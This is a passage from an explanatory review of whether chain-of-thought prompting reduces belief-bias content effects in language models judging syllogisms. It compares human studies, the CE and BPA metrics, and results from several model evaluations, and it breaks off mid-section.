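# Does chain-of-thought prompting remove content effects in language models, or rationalise plausible conclusions?

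## What content effects are and how they are measured

A content effect is the influence of an argument's subject matter on a judgement that should depend only on the argument's form. Psychologists have long called this belief bias. When people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises, they tend to say yes if they find the conclusion believable and no if they don't. Large language models show the same tendency.

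Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting is a common way to improve a language model's reasoning by having it write out its steps before it answers. Writing the steps may shift the model's processing towards the form of the argument, but the steps may also only rationalise an answer that plausibility has already fixed. Published results give some support to both possibilities. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found a much smaller content effect when models wrote steps, while Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, warn that the bias can survive in the steps. These findings are compatible, but explaining why requires some precise terms.

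### Validity, soundness and plausibility

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, in which the premises connect two terms through a third term they share. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so consistently replacing every noun with a different one doesn't change it. A sound argument is a valid one with true premises. A statement, here usually the conclusion, is plausible if it is true or believable in the real world. Plausibility comes in degrees, but Bertolazzi and colleagues, like most people who test language models, treat it as a yes-or-no matter and count a conclusion as plausible if it is factually true.

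An argument can be valid or invalid, and its conclusion can be plausible or implausible, which gives four kinds of item. The examples below come from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026).

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
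| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The robins argument is sound. The whales argument is valid but unsound because its first premise is false. If all mammals walked, whales would have to walk too, so the false conclusion is evidence against the premise, not the inference.

The roses argument is the misleading one, because all three of its sentences are true. Its form is "all A need C; B need C; therefore B are A". Substituting insects for A, mice for B and oxygen for C gives the mice argument, which has true premises and a false conclusion. The form is therefore invalid, and although roses are flowers, this does not follow from the premises.

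A reasoner who judged each argument only by whether its conclusion was believable would get the robin and mouse items right and the whale and rose items wrong. The robin and mouse items are belief-consistent, because logic and belief give the same answer. The whale and rose items are belief-conflict, because the two answers differ, and only these items can show whether a reasoner is following logic or belief.

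### The effect in people

The standard experiment comes from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). Studies of belief bias went back to the 1920s, but many had poorly worded problems or weak statistics. People also often misread "all A are B" as "all B are A", which alone could produce apparent bias. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises that mean the same in either direction ("no A are B", "some C are B").

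One of their valid arguments had the premises that no cigarettes are inexpensive and that some addictive things are inexpensive, and concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises but not in the conclusion makes the argument invalid. If every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, and some other cigarettes were inexpensive and not addictive, the new premises would be true and the conclusion false. In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic read such premises in short passages written like news articles. The instructions told them to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage who accepted each kind of argument in this experiment and the two later ones.

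| Experiment | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, participants accepted plausible conclusions at the same rate whether or not they followed from the premises. Validity made a difference only when the conclusion was implausible, where 46% accepted the valid arguments and 8% the invalid ones. The second experiment showed that the prose passages did not cause the effect, since people who saw only the premises responded in much the same way. In the third, Evans and colleagues changed the instructions to stress logical necessity, and a large effect remained, which makes it hard to argue that people had simply misunderstood the task.

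It is less clear why belief should matter more for invalid arguments. People may accept conclusions they agree with and check the logic only of those they dislike. Or they may check the logic first and rely on belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. Evans and colleagues also acknowledged that their materials might explain the difference, because raters had found the "true" conclusions very believable but had placed the "false" ones, on average, only about a point below the middle of a seven-point scale.

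### The first tests on language models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) applied this design to language models, starting with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The journal version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), added four more models (three variants of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5) and nearly a thousand human participants. All five models are now several generations old, but the design is still used.

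The researchers used three tasks and wrote new items for each, because the classic items are widely available online and probably in the training data.

- In the simplest task the model completes a comparison. Given "if puddles are bigger than seas, then", it must choose "seas are smaller than puddles" over the believable but wrong "seas are bigger than puddles".
- The syllogism task has twelve sets of four arguments. Each set uses the same three terms to build one item of each kind, so that no combination of validity and plausibility has a monopoly on particular words.
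- The Wason selection task shows four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7, and the correct cards to turn over are D and 7. Most people pick D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 and the cards show drinks and ages.

None of the models wrote any reasoning. For the syllogisms, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences "The argument is valid." and "The argument is invalid." They corrected for how probable each sentence was after the instructions alone, and took the sentence with the higher corrected probability as the model's answer.

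On the simple comparisons, neither people nor models showed a significant effect on accuracy, because nearly all of them scored close to 100%. On syllogisms, all five models and the human participants were more accurate when belief agreed with logic. The published charts give no exact figures, but the regression tables in the longer version of the paper imply them for three models. Chinchilla got 75% of belief-consistent items and 44% of belief-conflict items right, PaLM 2-M got 85% and 27%, and Flan-PaLM 2, a version with extra training in following instructions, got 92% and 50%. Guessing between the two answers would give about 50%, so on belief-conflict items PaLM 2-M was following the conclusion's plausibility rather than the logic. On the Wason task, three of the models did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the other two showed the same tendency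 just short of significance.

The two versions of the paper also show how much a content effect can depend on the format of the question. In 2022 Chinchilla was strongly biased even on the simple comparisons, where it beat chance only when the right answer was believable. In 2024 it showed no significant effect on that task, after the researchers had added instructions and displayed both options in the prompt, as they had to for human participants. Format also affected the results on syllogisms. When Dasgupta and colleagues had Chinchilla pick the valid conclusion from a list of every possible one, instead of judging a single finished argument, it was right 70–80% of the time against a chance level of 8%, and plausibility hardly mattered. A biased result therefore does not show that a model lacks logical ability, because the model may have a good deal that the question format fails to bring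 out. Chain-of-thought prompting is partly a change in how the question is asked, so it may bring out some of that ability.

### Written steps, and three separate questions

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. If the model writes steps first, those steps become part of the input from which it computes the answer. The simplest form of chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting adds an instruction such as "Think through step by step", which Poddar and colleagues used. But their prompt then required a reply of exactly one word, so a model that obeyed would have written no visible steps, even though the condition was labelled CoT.

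Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning before answering, without any special prompt. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach a correct result. The Qwen-3 models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested are reasoning models. A reasoning trace is the text of the steps that a prompted model or a reasoning model writes.

Debate about whether CoT "fixes" belief bias tends to run three questions together:

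1. Does the content effect persist when the model writes steps?
2. Do the written steps support the conclusion?
3. Did the written steps produce the answer?

These three questions call for different evidence. Whether the effect persists is a statistical question, which requires many items of all four kinds but no reading of traces. Whether the steps support the conclusion is a question of logic, and a careful reader can settle it for a single trace. To find out whether the steps produced the answer, researchers have to alter the steps and see if the answer changes, or examine the model's internals, because reading the trace cannot settle a causal question.

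Suppose a model is given the roses argument, a stock example in this literature that appears in several variants. The example may have appeared so often in its training data that the answer "invalid" is settled before the model writes anything. The model then writes out the mice counterexample correctly. There is no content effect, and the steps fully support the answer but did not produce it.

Now suppose another model reverses the first premise, writing that anything that needs water is a flower, and concludes "valid" from that line. Without that line, its answer would change. The steps did produce the answer, but they don't support it. The content effect is still present; it occurred earlier, when plausibility made a bad step seem natural to write.

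Steps that a model writes after its answer is in effect fixed are post-hoc reasoning. They are also rationalisation if they give reasons other than those that produced the answer. The model that remembered the roses example was rationalising, even though every line it wrote was correct. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer, and it is separate from correctness. Evans and colleagues drew a similar distinction in people, interpreting some participants' spoken explanations as rationalisations and others as real reasoning from the premises.

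### Two scores

To measure whether the effect persists, researchers need a number. Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect, CE, from a model's accuracy A on each of the four kinds of item:

CE = ½ × [ (A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)) ]

Each inner bracket is the advantage that a helpful conclusion gives, first among valid arguments and then among invalid ones. CE is 0 if plausibility makes no difference on average and 1 if it decides every answer. A negative value means a bias against plausible conclusions. Regrouping the terms gives

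CE = ½ × [ A(valid, plausible) + A(invalid, implausible) ] − ½ × [ A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, plausible) ]

If the four cells hold equal numbers of items, CE is accuracy on belief-consistent items minus accuracy on belief-conflict items. The students in Evans and colleagues' first experiment were right on 92% of belief-consistent problems and 27% of belief-conflict ones, a CE of 0.65.

The condition about equal cells matters because unequal cells can make a model appear biased even when it ignores content. Poddar and colleagues also score bias as accuracy on belief-consistent items minus accuracy on belief-conflict items, but they count arguments made of nonsense words as having unbelievable conclusions. Their totals imply 18 valid-believable items, 58 valid-unbelievable, 20 invalid-believable and 64 invalid-unbelievable. A model that answered "invalid" to every item would be right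 on 64 of the 82 belief-consistent items and 20 of the 78 belief-conflict items, for a bias of 52 percentage points. Its CE, which averages the cells before comparing them, would be 0. The largest bias in that study was about 47 points, and some of it could come from a tendency to answer "invalid".

Maraia and colleagues wanted one figure that rewards correct answers but penalises getting them through plausibility. Their bias-penalised accuracy, BPA, is

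BPA = accuracy × (1 − |gap|)

where the gap is again accuracy on belief-consistent items minus accuracy on belief-conflict items, with its sign removed.

Suppose a model is tested on equal numbers of four kinds of item, and its accuracy is 95% on valid-plausible items, 60% on valid-implausible, 90% on invalid-implausible and 65% on invalid-plausible. Accuracy is higher when plausibility matches validity, by 35 points on valid items and 25 points on invalid ones, so CE is 0.30. Overall accuracy is the mean of the four figures, 77.5%, so BPA is 77.5 × 0.70, or 54.25.

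An unbiased model with an accuracy of 54.25%, barely above chance, would have the same BPA. The two models would have little in common, which is a reason to report accuracy and CE alongside any BPA. CE also loses information, because it averages two advantages that can be very different. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B without written steps had a CE of 0.21, the average of a 36-point advantage among valid arguments and a 6-point advantage among invalid ones. Its bias was almost entirely a tendency to reject valid arguments for false conclusions. Evans and colleagues' students, by contrast, showed a larger advantage among invalid arguments (84 points) than among valid ones (46 points).

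### What the scores can hide

Near-ceiling accuracy can hide a bias. With equal numbers of items in each cell, the gap cannot exceed twice the error rate, so a model that is right 98% of the time cannot have a CE above 0.04, however strongly plausibility influences it. In the simple comparisons in Lampinen and colleagues' study, for example, accuracy showed no significant content effect, but there were signs of one in the probabilities the models gave to each option. A CE close to zero on easy items is therefore weak evidence that plausibility no longer influences the model, and the effect may reappear on harder items.

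Difference scores also mix two faults, a difficulty that predates language models. Plausibility might make a reasoner more willing to say "valid" across the board, or worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Accuracy on an invalid argument is 100% minus the rate of accepting it, so the CE formula reduces to the average acceptance of plausible conclusions minus the average acceptance of implausible ones. In Evans and colleagues' first experiment that is 92 minus 27, the same 65 points as before. CE therefore measures the shift in willingness to say "valid", but by itself it doesn't show whether the reasoner has become worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

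Psychologists had thought that people were worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions were plausible, since the students accepted valid arguments 38 points more often than invalid ones when conclusions were implausible, but equally often when they were plausible. Dube, Rotello and Heit objected in 2010 that raw percentages do not support this conclusion, because a difference of a few points near 92% is not comparable with the same difference near 50%. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants using signal detection theory, which treats each judgement as a comparison between a noisy impression of an argument's strength and a threshold for saying "valid". Across all the data, plausibility did not change how well people told valid from invalid arguments, although it seemed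 to for some individuals, depending on their reasoning ability.

Under the same model, CE could fall sharply in a CoT experiment even if plausibility still moved the threshold as far as before. Suppose valid arguments feel stronger than invalid ones by one standard deviation on average, and a plausible conclusion lowers the threshold by one standard deviation compared with an implausible one. With the thresholds placed symmetrically, accuracy is 67% and CE is 0.34. If the difference in strength rises to four standard deviations and the threshold shift stays the same, accuracy rises to 96% and CE falls to 0.06. CE falls because fewer arguments are close enough to the threshold for the shift to affect whether they are accepted.

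Poddar and colleagues argue that the objection does not apply to their difference score because models give yes-or-no answers rather than confidence ratings. This defence seems inadequate, since a yes-or-no answer can also come from applying a threshold to a graded impression. Trippas and colleagues offer a better solution, having found that yes-or-no data are enough if one analyses them with probit or logit regression, which allows for the compression of percentages near 0 and 100, instead of subtracting percentages. When a paper reports only CE or BPA, an improvement after CoT may mean that plausibility influences answers less, that the model's logical reasoning improved while the influence of plausibility stayed the same, or some of both.

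## How far step-by-step prompting lowers the effect on syllogisms

Researchers can test whether written steps lower the content effect by giving a model the same arguments twice, once for an immediate answer and once with steps, and comparing its CE in the two conditions. The early studies of step-by-step reasoning on syllogisms did not make this comparison. Later papers still cite three of them as evidence on the question, although each lacks a CE for at least one of the two conditions.

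### What the early studies left out

*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) comes closest to measuring how far step-by-step prompting lowers the effect. It tested twelve models from the Pythia and LLaMA families on a multiple-choice task with two premises and nine options: the eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". Each model was prompted with "Let's think this through, step by step" and wrote out some reasoning before answering. To measure the influence of belief, the researchers compared premises that led to a plausible conclusion with premises that led to an implausible one. LLaMA-3 8B found a correct conclusion in 71% of the plausible cases and 53% of the implausible ones. Seven of the eight LLaMA models did worse when the correct conclusion was implausible, while the largest instruction-trained one did slightly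 better.

Belief still mattered when these models wrote steps, but the study can't show whether the steps reduced its effect, because the researchers ran no matching condition without them. In the closest comparison, LLaMA-3 8B saw five solved examples made of nonsense words and then answered at once. The gap between plausible and implausible conclusions was only 4 or 5 points in that test, against 18 with steps. But the examples left at least as much bias as the steps did on a second measure, which counts how often a model chose a believable conclusion when the correct one was unbelievable, and the reverse. Since the test added examples and removed steps at the same time, neither result isolates the effect of the steps. The steps were also very short, because the researchers stopped the reasoning after 50 tokens for base models and 70 for instruction-trained ones, which is two or three sentences.

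Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism*, had the other half of the comparison. Their dataset, NeuBAROCO, has 790 problems in English and Japanese, adapted from a test that psychologists had used on people. They called a problem congruent if all its sentences fitted common sense and incongruent if at least one did not. When GPT-4 answered immediately in English, it got 76% of congruent problems right and 62% of incongruent ones. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 56% and 37%. (This gap is not quite a CE. An invalid argument with an implausible conclusion counts as incongruent, although belief would help with it.)

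They then had both models explain their reasoning on 90 problems, but reported only overall accuracy, so the results don't show whether the gap narrowed. GPT-4 was right on 78% of the English problems when it explained its reasoning in ordinary language, and on 83% when it first translated the sentences into logical notation. When translating first, it gave 15 wrong answers but made only 3 wrong translations, so most of its errors came after it had translated the premises correctly. Translating first lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the English problems from 59% to 52%.

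Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) designed the syllogisms in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* so that belief would play no role. They used unrelated occupations and hobbies, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, because hardly anyone has a view on whether some hunters are swimmers. They found that Google's PaLM 2 models still made other errors that people make, even when reasoning step by step. For example, when told that no artists are bakers and that all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists. PaLM 2 models of every size did badly on premises of this form. They also almost never answered "nothing follows", although that was the right answer for 37 of the 64 possible pairs of premises. The models recognised many more of these cases when the researchers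 asked about one conclusion at a time, without step-by-step reasoning.

Maraia and colleagues cite both Ozeki's and Eisape's work as evidence that step-by-step prompting brings only marginal improvement. That may be true of accuracy, but neither group measured belief bias in models that were writing out steps.

### Ten models with and without steps

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi made the missing comparison in 2025, in the study that introduced the CE score. They built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, covering all 64 pairs of premises, and scored the models on 384 of them. In the direct condition, they told the model to reply only with "valid" or "invalid". In the CoT condition, they told it to think step by step before answering and to put its final answer after a fixed marker. They also asked the four Qwen3 models to keep their thinking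 concise.

| Model | CE, direct | CE, with steps | Accuracy, direct (%) | Accuracy, with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 75.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 0.072 | 77.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.095 | 81.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 80.6 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.014 | 86.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.017 | 86.5 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
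| Gemma3-4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | 81.0 | 89.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 87.3 | 97.5 |

The content effect (CE) fell in nine of the ten models, and accuracy rose in all ten. The average CE fell from 0.23 to 0.05, a change too large to put down to chance. The published percentages imply between 75 and 120 test items of each kind, which gives a single CE a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.04 if the items are independent. The remaining CEs of 0.147 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.095 in Qwen2.5-32B are therefore clearly above zero. The values near zero are too close together to rank, so a CE of 0.003 is not meaningfully better than one of 0.017.

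Without step-by-step prompting, Qwen2.5-7B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 29% of the valid arguments with an implausible one. With step-by-step prompting, it accepted 96% and 71%. Accuracy rose by 42 points on the arguments where belief had reduced it most, but a difference of 25 points remained between the two groups.

### Is plausibility weaker, or is the logic better?

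CE alone can't answer this, but the distribution of the remaining errors gives some indication. If plausibility had no influence and the four kinds of item had equal weight, about half of the errors would be on belief-conflict items. Bertolazzi and colleagues' published accuracies imply that, across the ten models, the share was about 85% with direct answers and 76% with steps. The models made less than a third as many errors when they wrote steps, but most of the remaining errors were in the direction of plausibility.

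The signal detection approach that Trippas and colleagues applied to human data gives a more direct answer. It gives separate figures, both in standard deviations, for how far a plausible conclusion shifts the model towards saying "valid" and for how well the model separates valid arguments from invalid ones. The conversion breaks down when a model is right on exactly 100% of some kind of item, which leaves three of the ten models. Applied to their published accuracies, it gives these results:

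| Model | Shift from plausibility, direct | Shift, with steps | Separation, direct | Separation, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

These figures are rough, because some depend on one or two errors in a hundred items, but the three models seem to have improved in different ways. All three became better at telling valid syllogisms from invalid ones. In Qwen3-8B, the influence of plausibility also nearly disappeared. In Qwen2.5-14B, it fell by about half, while CE fell by 80%. Even if plausibility had kept its full influence on Qwen2.5-14B, the model's improvement at telling valid from invalid would have lowered its CE from 0.36 to about 0.16, which is most of the drop.

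Qwen3-32B was the one model whose CE stayed about the same, at 0.063 without steps and 0.064 with them, because two changes offset each other. The steps raised its accuracy on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions from 86% to 97.5%, and the bias among invalid arguments almost vanished. Its accuracy on valid arguments with implausible conclusions fell from 90% to 87%, and the bias among valid arguments nearly doubled. A difference of two or three points here is only a couple of items, so I would not read much into the apparent rise in bias among valid arguments, but there is no sign that it fell.

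### Asking for steps and getting them

All these figures come from one wording of the prompt. Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried two paraphrases, which made little difference for most models. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, averaged a CE of 0.341 without steps and 0.092 with them across the three versions. The wording mattered more for Qwen2.5-7B, whose CE under the CoT prompts averaged 0.226 with a standard deviation of 0.116. Its accuracy under those prompts averaged 75.5%, almost the same as its 75.0% with direct answers.

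This is because the model mostly wrote no steps under the two paraphrases. One included the instruction to "think through each step methodically", but the model still usually replied with only a verdict. Qwen3-4B did the same under one paraphrase. The researchers therefore excluded these three combinations of model and prompt and ran a regression on the other 57. CE was 0.188 higher with direct answering than with CoT, after adjusting for a measure taken from the models' internal representations.

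Qwen2.5-7B didn't write out steps when two paraphrases of the original prompt asked for them. Subtracting the original prompt from the published averages gives its results on those paraphrases. Its CE averaged about 0.27, well below the 0.43 it averaged with direct answers, but this was because it answered "invalid" more often, without any improvement in logic. Its accuracy averaged only 68%. It accepted about 65% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 16% of those with implausible ones, and rejected nearly all invalid arguments of either sort. The gap between plausible and implausible conclusions narrowed because the model now got many valid, plausible arguments wrong, where it had been nearly perfect before.

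Leaving out such cases is reasonable when estimating the effect of written steps, but the failures belong in the average when estimating the effect of adding "think step by step" to a prompt. Medical researchers face the same choice when some patients in a trial don't take the drug. They can estimate the effect of taking the drug or the effect of prescribing it, which is usually smaller.

Other studies leave the same uncertainty. Poddar and colleagues asked for step-by-step thinking and a one-word reply in the same prompt. Eisape and colleagues removed the step-by-step phrase from their prompt for one of the smaller PaLM 2 models, and the results were broadly similar, with only moderately lower accuracy. Their models weren't trained to follow instructions, so the phrase may have had little effect on what the models wrote. A small difference in results between two prompts is weak evidence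 about reasoning unless someone has checked that the written outputs differ too.

### Why Maraia and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion

Maraia and colleagues write that CoT "frequently inherits the same belief bias present in direct answers". They give an example in which a model accepts an invalid argument about cows and birds, and say the pattern appears consistently across belief-conflict cases. In their English results, however, all six models scored higher with CoT. The table gives the models' bias-penalised accuracy (BPA).

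| Model | BPA, direct | BPA, with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 72.3 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79.4 | 86.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 |
| Ministral-14B | 63.9 | 76.2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what CoT is compared with. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared it with direct answers, and it did well. Maraia and colleagues were mainly interested in their own method, which alters a model's activations while it runs and raised the average English BPA to 97. CoT averaged 72, which was 14 points better than no intervention, but they describe it as the weakest of the methods they tested.

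Three models appear in both studies, and converting the results of Bertolazzi and colleagues to BPA puts them on the same scale.

| Model | Bertolazzi and colleagues, direct | With steps | Maraia and colleagues, direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 76.5 | 50.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.1 | 96.8 | 72.3 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.5 | 94.1 | 79.4 | 86.8 |

Writing steps raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 32 points in one study and 31 in the other. The two stronger models scored about the same in both studies without steps, but writing steps raised their scores by 29 and 19 points in the first study and by 11 and 7 in the second.

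The instructions probably explain some of this. Maraia and colleagues asked for concise reasoning that finished within a few sentences, and they cut off the output at 512 tokens, a few hundred words. Such a limit would most harm a model that makes good use of longer reasoning, and Qwen3-14B is a reasoning model. The request for brevity can't be the whole explanation, since Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked the Qwen3 models to be concise, though not to stop after a few sentences.

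The two groups also extracted answers differently. Bertolazzi and colleagues had the model put its verdict after a fixed marker. Maraia and colleagues used a program that searched for phrases such as "final answer" or "therefore" followed by "valid" or "invalid" and, if it found none, looked for either word in the last 200 characters. If a model ran out of tokens mid-argument, the program could have mistaken a provisional remark for the verdict. Such errors lower accuracy, and with it BPA, even when they are unrelated to plausibility.

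Maraia and colleagues told the models in their CoT prompt to ignore the meaning, realism and plausibility of the statements, an instruction that Bertolazzi and colleagues did not give. This should have helped CoT. Unless the direct-answer prompt contained the same instruction, some of the improvement may be due to the instruction rather than the step-by-step reasoning.

It is also not entirely clear which runs produced the figures. Maraia and colleagues divided their data into three folds and say that, because of cost, they ran CoT on only one fold and three models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Yet their main table gives English CoT scores for all six models. They don't describe how they obtained the scores for the other three, which include two of the three models in the comparison above.

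Even so, CoT did little for Mistral-7B, whose BPA rose by only 4 points. A BPA of 34.3 means that, unless the model did worse than guessing, its accuracy was at least 31 points higher on belief-consistent items than on belief-conflict ones. The claim that the bias survives in the steps is plainly right for this model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a BPA of 81.7 limits the gap to about 13 points, because a larger gap would require more errors than the score allows.

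### Languages other than English

Maraia and colleagues also translated the arguments into nine other languages. In French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese, CoT raised the average BPA of the three models tested both ways from 38.9 to 50.1. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B each gained about 15 points, and Mistral-7B gained 4. The paper's own averages show a much smaller rise, from 47.8 to 50.1, because the direct-answer average also includes three models that are missing from the CoT average, and these are mostly the stronger ones.

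The same correction made little difference in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, for which models have seen much less training text. The average for the three models rose from 49.9 to 52.9. Gemma-2-9B gained nearly 7 points, Mistral-7B gained 2 and Qwen-2.5-7B did not improve. The average gain of 3 points may not be real, because when Maraia and colleagues scored their own method on the single fold instead of all three, its results in these languages changed by up to 3.5 points.

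BPA is also hard to interpret at this level, because a model that guessed at random would score 50. Without CoT, Mistral-7B scored 47.6 in the three low-resource languages and 30.2 in English. It probably scored lower in English because it understood the sentences well enough for their plausibility to mislead it, not because it reasoned worse in English. If CoT leaves BPA unchanged in the low-resource languages, the steps may have failed to reduce a bias, or the model may have understood too little to show much bias or logical reasoning.

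### Worked examples with steps

Developers can also show a model solved problems with the reasoning written out, rather than only asking it for steps. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, compared several prompts for a competition on judging syllogisms regardless of their content. For Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, the content effect was 3.83 points on a 100-point scale with ordinary examples and 10.11 with examples that included step-by-step reasoning, even though one of the examples explicitly warned against being swayed by a believable conclusion. Chain-of-thought prompts did help Qwen3-32B, whose content effect had not changed in the tests by Bertolazzi and colleagues. Across the three models tested, the content effect was lowest on average with a minimal prompt that asked the model to identify the logical structure before answering.

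These comparisons used only 200 arguments, or about 50 of each kind. At the reported accuracies of about 80% to 89%, a CE from a sample that small has a standard error of around 5 points, so a 6-point rise in one model could easily be chance. The ordinary examples for Maverick also came with explicit rules of validity, so its two prompts differed in more than the steps. Another entry in the competition, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), warns that the data and metrics may not reliably separate a real content effect from noise. The official score magnifies the problem. It divides accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), so a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 if its CE is zero and 56 if its CE is one point.

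## Models trained to reason, and tasks beyond syllogisms

Three of the four Qwen3 reasoning models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested showed almost no content effect when they wrote out their reasoning. If training to reason causes this, other reasoning models should also ignore plausibility, even on arguments that look nothing like syllogisms. They mostly do ignore it on syllogisms, but the evidence from other tasks is thinner and harder to interpret because few studies compare arguments that differ only in plausibility.

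### Fourteen models on one set of syllogisms

Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models, using four prompts and three settings for output randomness. Four models, all able to reason before they reply, had an accuracy gap of less than two points between belief-consistent and belief-conflict items: 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.9 for GLM-4.6. These four also had a precision of 100%, which means they never called an invalid argument, like the one about roses, valid.

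Other models had much larger gaps. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, had a gap of 31.6 points. The gap was 28.0 points for Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, which looks like a clear counterexample to the idea that reasoning training removes the bias.

The study has unequal numbers of each kind of item, which makes a model that rejects too many arguments look biased. CE avoids this by weighting the four kinds equally, and it can be calculated from the published precision and recall (recall is the share of valid arguments that a model accepted). The table gives CE in points, as a range where the published figures don't determine an exact value.

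| Model | Published gap (points) | CE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 5 to 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 10 to 13 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 28.0 | −3 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | −7.9 | 0 to 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | 13 to 15 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking accepted only 43% of the valid arguments (about 38% of those with plausible conclusions and 44% of the rest). It rejected far too many valid arguments, but plausibility had little to do with this. This is a guess, but its reasoning may sometimes have been cut off before it gave a verdict, and the scoring procedure defaults to "invalid" when "valid" has no majority. Gemma 3 27B erred in the other direction, accepting more than half of the invalid arguments. This made it look biased against plausible conclusions when it actually favoured them.

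Reweighting doesn't fix another problem with these scores. Nonsense-word arguments make up 80 of the 122 items counted as unbelievable, so the scores mostly compare plausible conclusions with meaningless ones and probably understate the effect of plainly false conclusions. Results on a separate measure are more reassuring for the four best models, which gave the same verdict 96.5% to 99.2% of the time when nonsense words replaced the real ones in an argument, compared with 81% for Llama 3.3 70B.

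Adding "Think through step by step" to the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy. Across 6,720 pairs of answers, the models were right only without the instruction in 389 pairs and only with it in 374. This is weak evidence about CoT, because the models had to reply in one word, so ordinary models could not write out steps, while a model like GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it replies whether or not it is told to. Six of the models also averaged above 95%, which left little room to improve. Poddar and colleagues compare the prompts only on accuracy and don't report the gap for each one, so their result doesn't show whether the instruction changed the content effect.

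### False premises and longer arguments

In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on six sets of problems, many with false premises. They used CoT prompts as the baseline and told the models to ignore whether the premises were true. On valid arguments, average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with the models' prior knowledge and 58% when it conflicted.

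Two of the 11 were reasoning models: OpenAI's o3-mini, and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table compares their gaps with the average for the other nine models. The researchers built the CounterLogic set from nine logical rules. LogicBench contains short passages, each with a question, and FOLIO contains brief stories whose conclusions can take up to seven steps to reach. The table omits the two remaining sets, which use reading passages with altered facts, because they had about fifteen problems that conflicted with the models' knowledge for every one that agreed with it.

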